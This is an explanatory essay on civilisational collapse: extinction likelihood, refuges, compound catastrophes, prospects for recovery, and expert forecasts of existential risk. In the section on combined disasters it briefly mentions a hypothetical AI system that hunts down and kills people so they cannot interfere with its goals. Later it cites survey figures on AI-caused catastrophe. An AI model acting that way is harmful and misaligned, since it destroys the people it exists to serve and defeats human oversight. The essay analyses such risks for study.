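Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, estimates the chance that the survivors of each of three catastrophes would die out within about a generation. Rodriguez assumes that each catastrophe has caused the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems to fail for more than six months. Rodriguez gives the estimates in words, such as "very unlikely", and Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, lists the range of probabilities that each phrase stands for.

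| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's estimate of the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 800 million | Severe damage to infrastructure, and a nuclear winter or similar cooling | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, possibly with biological weapons | 10–30% |

Rodriguez thinks extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

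The first scenario may not lead to collapse. Rodriguez expects that some regions would keep their essential systems running, and a commenter on the essay adds that losing half the population would also halve the demand for food. If those systems failed everywhere, stored goods would last billions of people no more than about a year. Rodriguez expects a violent struggle over supplies that would leave 10–100 million people alive, which is not close to extinction.

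Supplies would last longer with fewer survivors. A population of 800,000 could in theory live on leftover grain for centuries, but the grain would spoil first. Rodriguez expects the survivors to have at least several years to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how, since Rodriguez estimates that 1–2 billion people are subsistence farmers. However, a disaster that killed nearly everyone would kill nearly all of these farmers too.

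Several European expeditions show how badly survivors could fail. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit had lived for generations. In Australia, the Burke and Wills expedition ate nardoo, a local plant that depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless people prepare it in a particular way. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook describes most of the techniques the explorers lacked. Catching a seal is much harder than reading about how to do it, but survivors would also have knives, tarpaulins, boats and some tinned food.

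Rodriguez's main argument is that humanity would go extinct only if many separate groups all died out. The table below divides the 800,000 survivors of the third scenario into groups in different ways, assuming that each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out.

| Groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 people | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 people | 45% |
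| 8 groups of 100,000 people | 92% |

The calculated risk of extinction is higher with fewer, larger groups only because every group is given the same 99% chance of failure, whatever its size. Rodriguez finds that too pessimistic for larger groups and would put the chance at no more than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. At those limits, the chance of extinction is about 0.02% with 80 groups of 10,000 and 17% with eight groups of 100,000.

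The assumption of independence matters more than any of these figures. If there were a 10% chance of a shared shock that no group could survive, such as a much longer winter than expected, the chance of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were. Rodriguez's estimate of 10–30% is far above the 0.03% in the first row, so it evidently allows for shared dangers or much less favourable groupings. Rodriguez describes the essay as a first step and spent only an hour or so researching some of its questions, so its arguments are more useful than its percentages.

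War among the survivors is another uncertainty. Rodriguez expects most fighting to stop once the remaining people have enough to eat, and doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction. Some readers of the essay disagree on both points. People also fight for power or revenge, or because each side fears that the other will strike first. And survivors might get a missile base or a laboratory working again long before they restored treaties or a stable balance of power. A milder collapse could be more dangerous in this respect, because more weapons would still be usable.

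This objection is a good reason to be less confident about the long run. It affects the estimates in the table less, because they cover about a generation and exclude a separate second catastrophe. A later war would also have to reach people scattered over several continents. The danger would be much greater if nearly all the survivors were in one place, such as Australia after a severe nuclear winter.

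### Small populations and refuges

If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive. Rodriguez estimates that the minimum viable population, with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, is 100–1,000 people with a reasonable balance of men and women. By that estimate, there would be at least 800 times as many survivors as needed.

A population below the minimum can still survive. Rodriguez points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600–800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several genetic diseases. But those ancestors could trade with and learn from the much larger populations around them, which a few hundred people with no neighbours could not do.

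Isolated islands are a closer comparison. Aboriginal Tasmanians, who probably numbered a few thousand, lived for at least 8,000 years without known contact with mainland Australia. Much smaller Polynesian communities on the remote Pacific islands of Pitcairn and Henderson had disappeared before Europeans arrived, probably after trade with the larger island of Mangareva stopped. A few thousand skilled people can last a long time in a healthy environment, but the survivors of a catastrophe might lack both the skills and the environment.

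The genetic minimum may also be too low for a population that faces bad harvests and epidemics, which harm many people at once. Hamilton and Walker calculated that allowing for such events raises the minimum for indigenous populations in Brazil from 100 people to 10,000. If they are right, 800,000 people living in bands of a few hundred would be much less safe than the genetic minimum implies.

Small bands could improve their chances by joining together. If the survivors lived in groups of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. In practice, people would gather near rivers, roads and abandoned towns, and could signal with fires or radios. The groups might avoid each other at first for fear of infection or attack, but Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all continue to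 do so for a generation.

Isolation also protects people, as it did in Samoa in 1918. American Samoa quarantined ships and had no recorded deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation works best against diseases that people carry and does not protect against reduced sunlight.

*No Place to Hide?*, a review of where people would be safest, concludes that nowhere is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but still depends on trade and international cooperation. Islands, countries that grow their own food and countries with good governments have an advantage. Isolation helps in some catastrophes and hurts in others. A remote island may escape a pandemic but run out of imported fuel, while a country with many trading partners can get help after a local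 disaster but is more exposed to infection.

Purpose-built refuges could add some protection. Karim Jebari has proposed underground shelters that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Constant occupation matters because a virus with a long incubation period could infect people before anyone knew to close the doors. Nick Beckstead argues that such shelters would add little, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing bunkers already provide some insurance. But submarines usually carry food for only a few months and their crews are mostly men, so one submarine would be a poor start for a new population, though it could help a larger group of survivors.

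### How combined disasters could cause extinction

Most of the reassuring evidence concerns one disaster at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that two global catastrophes in quick succession could cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A bomb at another airport had diverted flights there, and the parked aircraft blocked the usual route to the runway. This disabled a safety measure that would normally have prevented the collision.

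The same could happen on a global scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that lacks the resources to deflect an asteroid. An asteroid is so unlikely to arrive during the recovery that this combination adds very little risk. Combinations in which one disaster causes the next are much more dangerous.

Suppose a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening in a given century. If they are unrelated, the chance that both happen within ten years of each other is about 0.2%. But if a war had a 20% chance of leading to a pandemic within ten years, perhaps because bombs damaged laboratories or a losing government released a biological weapon, the chance of a war followed by a pandemic would be 2%. Cold and hunger would make people more vulnerable to the disease, and refugees could carry it to places the war had not damaged.

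Some people would probably survive even that. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined. But some past mass extinctions were probably so severe because different stresses reinforced each other. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the climate warmed while the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen.

The strongest case for extinction involves a threat that could reach people everywhere. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread through soil, crops, animals and people on every continent. Nobody has made such an organism. If one did spread this way, farmers in New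 Zealand and foragers in the Amazon could face the same danger at the same time, so living in many separate groups would protect humans much less.

Deliberate attackers could have a similar effect by seeking out survivors. Few human groups would want to kill everyone, and fewer still could reach every island. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a hypothetical AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Past plagues and eruptions are little help in estimating that risk, because they involved no deliberate search for survivors.

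## Evidence on whether civilisation would recover

A global collapse that people survive is an existential catastrophe only if their descendants never rebuild. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the chance of a global collapse is 10% and the chance of extinction is 0.01%. If survivors failed to rebuild in one case out of 50, the chance of a permanent collapse would be about 0.2%, or 20 times the chance of extinction.

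The chance of recovery depends on what counts as recovery. A world of farming villages would have recovered if the standard is farming, but not if it is industry. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovered society need not recreate today's institutions or technologies. They also think anyone who predicts a permanent loss must explain why rebuilding would stay impossible.

### How often farming, states and industry arose

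After the last ice age ended around 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world began farming independently, within about 5,000 years of each other. *Homo sapiens* had already existed for well over 100,000 years. The timing suggests that people could have farmed much earlier if the climate had been warm and stable. States also arose separately, for example in Egypt, China and the Andes, so neither farming nor state formation seems to need rare luck once the climate is suitable.

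Industrialisation is much harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and then spread. Trade carried British methods abroad so quickly that nobody else had time to invent them independently. We would therefore see a single origin whether industrialisation was almost inevitable or a fluke.

In a second essay on collapse, Rodriguez describes societies that may have come close to industrialising. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing with movable type and water-powered textile machines, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some historians think a large enough market could have led to industry in China or Rome. Others think industrialisation in Britain required an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and educated inventors.

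Britain's industrialisation is a single case, so it cannot establish how long industry usually takes to follow farming. If industry has a constant chance of appearing each year and takes 10,000 years on average, it has a 63% chance of appearing within the first 10,000 years. If it takes 90,000 years on average, the chance is about 10%. Britain's case is therefore only about six times as likely under the shorter average. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence for the shorter average, because people in a world without industry would probably not be asking the question.

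### Estimates of recovery time

Florian Jehn estimated recovery time by adding typical times for three stages. Jehn based the figure for farming partly on archaeology in the Near East and partly on the radiocarbon record of prehistoric populations, in which the longest downturn lasted about 2,000 years. For the growth of states, Jehn used an analysis of 23 regions in the Seshat databank, and for the last stage, the speed at which European workers left farming after about 1500.

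| End point | Jehn's estimate | Rodriguez's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Established farming | 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 after a partial setback | A matter of years in a stable climate |
| Complex pre-industrial states | Another 2,500 years | No separate estimate |
| Industry | Another 500 years | 100–3,700 years after farming returns, or 1,000–33,000 if Britain was lucky |

Jehn estimates that the transitions would take around 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming good conditions throughout. This excludes the time people might wait for each transition to begin. Song China, for example, was already a complex state, yet China did not industrialise for many centuries. Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to pre-industrial states within a few thousand years, but is quite uncertain whether they would get any further.

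Almost all of Rodriguez's estimate is the wait that Jehn leaves out. Rodriguez imagines that the survivors' descendants have returned to foraging, and assumes that industry would normally follow farming after 10,000 years on average. A more pessimistic version assumes that Britain had only a 10% chance of industrialising as early as it did, and the average wait becomes 90,000 years. Rodriguez then shortens these times to allow for what the old civilisation left behind.

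| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | × 0.5–1.5 |
| Knowledge from books and objects | × 1.1–2 |
| Faster population growth | × 1.1–3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | × 5–10 |
| Possible hostility to technology | × 0.9–1 |
| All five together | × 2.7–90 |

Surviving institutions make by far the largest difference, but Rodriguez calls that figure very speculative. Without it, the other factors have a combined effect of between 0.5 and 9, so recovery could be slower than the original rise of industry. The figure also fits badly with the rest of the scenario, because property law and the scientific method might outlast a government but seem less likely to survive generations of foraging.

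Rodriguez puts the chance of recovering technological civilisation at 97–99.99%. This is the chance that no natural disaster wipes out humanity during the wait, if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 870,000. The calculation treats recovery as certain for as long as people stay alive, so it cannot allow for an obstacle that never goes away. The result also depends on the yearly risk. At 1 in 14,000, which is almost certainly too high for natural causes, humanity would have only about a 9% chance of lasting 33,000 years. (Rodriguez's table gives 32% as the lowest figure for that case, which appears to be a mistake.)

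Rodriguez wrote the essay in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later as a rough draft, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. By then Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, but gave no new figure.

### Coal, oil and other energy

A recovering society could farm with simple tools, but making steel, cement, glass and artificial fertiliser takes a lot of heat, most of which now comes from fossil fuels. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes a 2015 essay by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding after a catastrophe. Dartnell asks whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels and answers "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

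That essay imagines a world with no accessible fossil fuels. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, Dartnell says survivors would struggle to reach much oil but could still dig plenty of coal from open pits. Rodriguez points out that one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. But modern surface mines use enormous machines, and the coal would not help survivors on another continent. A year's output also doesn't show how long the deposit will last.

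Charcoal, the main alternative, burns hot enough to smelt iron, and Brazilian steelmakers still use it on a large scale. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so the first generations would have plenty of wood. But as the population grew, people would need that land for food again. Competition for land also made firewood expensive in sixteenth-century England, which encouraged people to burn coal.

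Wind and water can supply electricity, but matching modern energy use would take a lot of simple machines. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000, counting all forms of energy, so one such windmill would support little more than one person at European levels of use. Survivors could live on far less energy, and would probably build their first factories beside rivers, as the British did.

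A shortage of fossil fuels therefore seems more likely to slow a first recovery than to prevent it. Early industry could run on a mixture of coal, charcoal and water power. This evidence has little bearing on whether a society could get from there to present technology, since nobody has shown that an economy based on charcoal could grow rich enough to make microchips or jet engines.

### Lost skills, libraries and scrap

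People can lose a skill even when examples of it are all around them. Islanders in the Torres group, in what is now Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. European builders largely gave up concrete after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are especially vulnerable to losing skills because most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teachers, and a small group is less likely to include the rare pupil who does better.

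Rodriguez's main reply is that modern societies have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, around 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Paper rots in damp air, so Rodriguez also counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Many of these may be in wetter areas, but even a few thousand in the dry regions would preserve the basics of medicine, chemistry and farming many times over.

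Books are less useful for skills that people learn by practice, such as surgery or welding. Survivors' descendants would also have to be able to read them. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, connect this problem to research on how to warn people in the distant future about buried nuclear waste, where a message can survive for thousands of years and still be useless if nobody understands it.

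Ruined cities would supply metal already mined and smelted. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts could also save much time. Toolmakers took 200–300 years to develop the first precise metal screw, but anyone who found one could use it to cut more. Scrap would be most valuable in the first century or so, before much of the steel had rusted.

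Survivors would also inherit crops that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. The seed vault in Svalbard, Norway, holds more than a million samples, but most survivors would be unable to reach it and would depend on seed from nearby fields and stores. They would have to keep planting this seed, because crops such as maize cannot spread their own.

Knowing what is possible would also help. People who know that germs cause disease can boil water and wash their hands without any industry, and someone who has heard that a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire produces electricity knows what to try. Earlier inventors had no such hints. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did.

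### A damaged climate, weapons and repeated collapse

Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because of climate change. Severe warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This would undermine the most reassuring historical evidence, because every independent origin of farming occurred in an unusually stable climate.

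The philosopher William MacAskill is less worried about warming as a cause of collapse. He considers warming of 7–10°C and finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse" (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). But a rich society with irrigation, fertiliser and trade could cope with heat that isolated villages could not. However, survivors could move towards the poles, a collapse would itself cut emissions, and current policies point to a little under 3°C of warming by 2100. Climate therefore seems a serious obstacle to recovery mainly if the collapse comes after much greater warming.

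Weapons that survived a collapse could interrupt a recovery. Many nuclear warheads need tritium, a gas that decays by half about every 12 years, so they would become unreliable without maintenance. But their plutonium and uranium last for thousands of years or more. A recovering state could reuse these materials without building the factories needed to produce them, and its neighbours might be unable to deter it.

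A society that recovers can collapse again. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues that each recovery is harder than the last because people have already used up the easiest resources. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources for one recovery, or even a few, but is much less sure about many. If the chances of four successive recoveries were 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% (invented figures), the chance of achieving all four would be 41%. Resources do not all run out in the same way, though. Coal is gone once people burn it, while much of the copper in a ruined city would still be there for the next society.

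### The positions of MacAskill and Belfield

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) has a chapter on collapse, which the video channel A Happier World summarises. It defines civilisational collapse as losing the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. If 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have modern tools, buildings and knowledge. According to the summary, even this would probably not cause a collapse, and humanity would probably recover, though returning to today's level could take centuries.

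The claim that there would be no collapse seems too optimistic. A tractor contains parts from many factories, and a factory that has lost 99% of its workers cannot make them. A Happier World also cites Hiroshima, whose population returned to its previous level within about a decade of the atomic bombing. But Hiroshima had the rest of Japan to help it, and survivors of a global catastrophe would have no such outside help. The case for eventual recovery is stronger, because it allows centuries for people to relearn what they lost.

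MacAskill (2022) stated his main reservation about recovery in a Twitter post: "unless we've used up all fossil fuels". He therefore sees the needs of future survivors as another reason to stop burning coal. This argument is sound, but the ordinary case for cutting emissions is much stronger because it does not depend on civilisation collapsing.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but does not rule out either. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Belfield says it matters more which "ethical and political systems might be dominant in a recovered world". A society could rebuild its industry and still be a lasting tyranny, which Toby Ord would class as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever escape it. That society would still count as a success in estimates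 based on farming or industry. There is very little evidence on which systems would dominate, because that depends on who survives and what lessons they draw from the disaster.

### A simulation of the next 1,000 years

In April 2026 Blanco and colleagues published a simulation of civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. They wanted to know how long a civilisation stays detectable from space, partly to explain why astronomers have found no signs of aliens. They simulated ten imagined futures for Earth, from an authoritarian state short of resources ("Big Brother is Watching") to an egalitarian society with plenty ("Golden Age"), running each 200 times with slightly different numbers.

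In each simulated year, technology grows and resources shrink, each by a fixed amount. A civilisation collapses when its resources run out or when a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for some decades, after which the program restores a set fraction of the original resources. The *duty cycle* is the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilisation is active, meaning it has resources left.

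Duty cycles ranged from 38% to 100%, and seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. "Living with the Land" had the lowest duty cycle. Under its main settings, it starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years and gets back 60 units, enough for another 24 years of activity. That makes about 384 active years out of 1,000, or 38%.

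The rate at which a civilisation uses resources and the fraction it gets back after a collapse usually changed the results most. If "Living with the Land" recovered 80% of its resources instead of 10%, it would be active for about 700 years. If it used only 0.1 units a year, it would never run out. Disasters mattered most in "Sword of Damocles", a high-technology future with a 0.5% chance of disaster every year. These rankings partly reflect the ranges the team tested. The highest rate of resource use was 25 times the lowest, for instance, while the fraction recovered varied only eightfold.

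In the model, the amount of technology that survived a collapse had a negligible effect. This follows from the equations, in which technology never affects resources and resources alone determine whether a civilisation is active. A society that kept all its machines would be dormant for exactly as long as one that lost them. The result is therefore no evidence that surviving tools or skills would be unimportant on Earth. Blanco and colleagues suggest that libraries and "recovery kits" would increase the fraction of resources recovered, but the model does not represent how knowledge would do that.

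Many of the other results also follow from the settings. "Golden Age" and another future, "Out of Eden", never collapse because they use up no resources and face no disasters. "Living with the Land" is supposed to be a low-impact society, yet it has the highest rate of resource use of the ten. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their settings for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. Unlike nature in the HANDY model, resources in their model never regrow while a civilisation is active, so forests and farmland run down in the same way as coal.

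The simulation described in *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse* (Vartan, 2026) cannot show how likely humanity is to recover, because it restarts every civilisation after every collapse. Vartan presents the results as a practical lesson for people on Earth, and using resources more slowly may well be good advice.

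## Expert surveys and forecasts

There are no past global collapses to count, so researchers who want a probability have to rely on people's judgement. Estimates from a conference questionnaire, one philosopher and a four-month forecasting tournament differ widely.

### How the main exercises worked

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford for their best guesses of the chance that each of eight dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from all causes was 19%. They warned that the survey was informal and that they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the reported medians are too high.

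In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his own estimates of the risk from each cause and put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six. He says the figures show only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the blogger MichaelA finds that margin surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject.

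The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. They could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

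The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so for distant years they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that people with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because superforecasters scored higher mainly by predicting each other well, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

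In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in the population to below 5,000.

### Which figures can be compared

The table gives the main results. The tournament medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the last row comes from a separate project on climate change, described below.

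| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants | Extinction | 2008–2100 | 19% | Tournament extinction figures, roughly |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | About 2020–2120 | 1 in 6 (17%) | None of the others |
| Tournament specialists | Over 10% die within five years | 2022–2100 | 20% | Superforecasters' 9% |
| Tournament specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022–2100 | 6% | Superforecasters' 1% |
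| Tournament superforecasters | Over 10% die within five years | 2022–2100 | 9% | Specialists' 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022–2100 | 1% | Specialists' 6% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Extinction that would not have happened without climate change | 2022–2100 | 1% | None of the others |

Ord's 17% covers permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19% from 2008. His estimate for extinction alone must be lower than 17%, unless he gives the other outcomes no chance. His longer period makes less difference, since at a constant yearly risk the superforecasters' 1% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.3% over a full century.

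None of these exercises gives a separate probability for lasting collapse. The tournament's catastrophe threshold counts deaths, so a disaster could meet it even if most governments survived, as they did in Europe during the Black Death. The five-year limit also excludes slow disasters. If failing harvests killed 15% of humanity at a steady rate over 30 years, the deaths in any five years would be far below the 10% threshold.

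### From catastrophe to extinction

Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how often it expects a catastrophe to end in extinction. For specialists this is 6/20, or 30%. For superforecasters it is 1/9, or about 11%. The two groups therefore disagree about survival as well as about the chance of a catastrophe. (These are ratios of medians, so they need not match what any individual believes.)

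The superforecasters' medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 0.2% of catastrophic natural pandemics. This pattern fits the evidence that extinction is most plausible when a threat can reach people everywhere.

### Environmental causes and new technology

| Cause | 2008 survey: extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction |
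|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 2% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural disease | 0.05% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Climate change | No figure | 0.1% | No figure | No figure |
| Other environmental damage | No figure | 0.1% | No figure | No figure |

In all three exercises, most of the estimated extinction or existential risk comes from new technology. In the 2008 survey, AI, engineered disease and nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) account for about three-quarters of the risk, if we add up the medians and count nuclear war only once. AI and engineered disease make up about 70% of the sum of Ord's figures, while climate change and other environmental damage together make up about 1%. Among the causes that superforecasters assessed in the tournament, AI accounts for about four-fifths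 of the extinction risk but only a quarter of the risk of catastrophe. Nuclear war accounts for half of the risk of catastrophe.

The tournament's disease estimates come from a separate survey that participants answered once, without discussion. The organisers left these questions out of the main event because funders worried that detailed debate might spread dangerous ideas. This makes the largest disagreement in the table harder to interpret. Ord thinks engineered disease is 33 times as great an existential risk as nuclear war, whereas superforecasters think it is about one-seventh as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

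Environmental figures are lacking partly because of what the question writers chose to ask. Sandberg and Bostrom did not list climate change or ecological damage, but several respondents added them as significant risks. A philanthropic foundation later asked Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to fill some of the gap. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), superforecasters estimate the chance that humans will go extinct with climate change as a *necessary* cause, meaning that extinction would not have happened without climate change, though there could be other causes too.

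One forecaster built such an estimate by listing the ways humanity could die out, giving each a probability, and multiplying it by the share of cases in which climate change would be essential. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction through nuclear war, with climate change essential in 10% of cases, adds 0.01% to the total. The total for all causes was 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000.

The group's combined forecast of 1% by 2100 is misleading. Nearly everyone answered between 0 and 1%, and the median of their exact answers was 0.00055%, about 1,800 times lower than the combined forecast. For 2300, the combined forecast was 3%, although 21 of the 26 forecasters answered 1% or less. One forecaster answered 55%, which would add about two percentage points to a simple average.

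These forecasters were much more worried about harm short of extinction. According to a summary of *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, they thought billions of deaths were possible, and their median forecast was that nearly 30% of the Amazon would become savannah by 2100. They also expected crop yields to keep rising. They distinguished societal collapse from extinction, calling it "another matter", but the project did not ask them how likely it was.

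In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord considers the existential risk from climate change lower than he did before, because emissions are well below the worst scenarios and very high climate sensitivity now looks less likely. He now considers nuclear risk higher because of the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, but he also says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction.

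### Surveys since the tournament

Recent surveys have focused on AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The first scenario already looks out of date, so the higher estimate is probably more relevant.

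Other surveys cover different outcomes. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts see a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. A country could suffer disruption in all three without collapsing. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome at 10% or more.

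The choice of participants can affect a survey's results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of human control was 70% if AI development goes ahead unimpeded. People who attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical, even of people at Harvard.

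### Checking the forecasts

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback takes so long and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Even waiting until 2100 would help very little. Specialists gave humanity a 94% chance of surviving until then, and superforecasters gave it 99%. If humanity does survive, someone who began with no preference between the two groups should be only about 51% confident in the superforecasters.

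The organisers have checked some of the shorter-term forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these questions was also not clearly related to beliefs about long-term risk, so we cannot use the results to judge which group to trust about extinction.

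Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists. These errors are reasons to raise the estimates of AI risk somewhat, and perhaps those of climate risk too.

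In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters and specialists still disagreed about the danger from AI after both groups assumed that systems able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. This assumption raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' from 2% to 6%.

Four months of discussion did not bring the groups much closer either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. In comments on the tournament's announcement, several participants offer a simpler explanation, saying that the work was tiring,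 replies came slowly, and they hardly knew their teammates.

### Selection, wording and definitions

The tournament's specialists were not a random sample of their professions. According to commenters on the announcement, who quote the tournament's report, 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One commenter says about half the specialists dropped out. Those who remained may have been unusually willing to take extreme scenarios seriously, although some people join the movement because they have studied the risks and found them alarming.

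The form of the question can change answers even more. When members of the public gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. People who see a percentage sign may start from familiar numbers between 1 and 99, an effect called anchoring. An employee of the institute expected specialists and superforecasters to be less susceptible because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. This is a plausible guess, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter. Published figures can also become anchors, so later estimates that resemble Ord's are not necessarily independent support for his.

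Vague definitions are another problem. Like Kemp and colleagues, *Existential Change* objects to definitions based on humanity's potential, which it calls a "fuzzy undefined idea". MichaelA raises a similar problem with Ord's 10% estimate for "unaligned" AI, which could cover only systems that seize power or also those that faithfully serve a dictator. The tournament's definitions are much clearer, but this is because they leave out permanent collapse.

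### Thorstad's criticism of Ord

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that leading estimates of existential risk are too high, and devotes four parts of a series of essays to climate change. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines Ord's evidence for his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and finds nothing that supports so high a figure.

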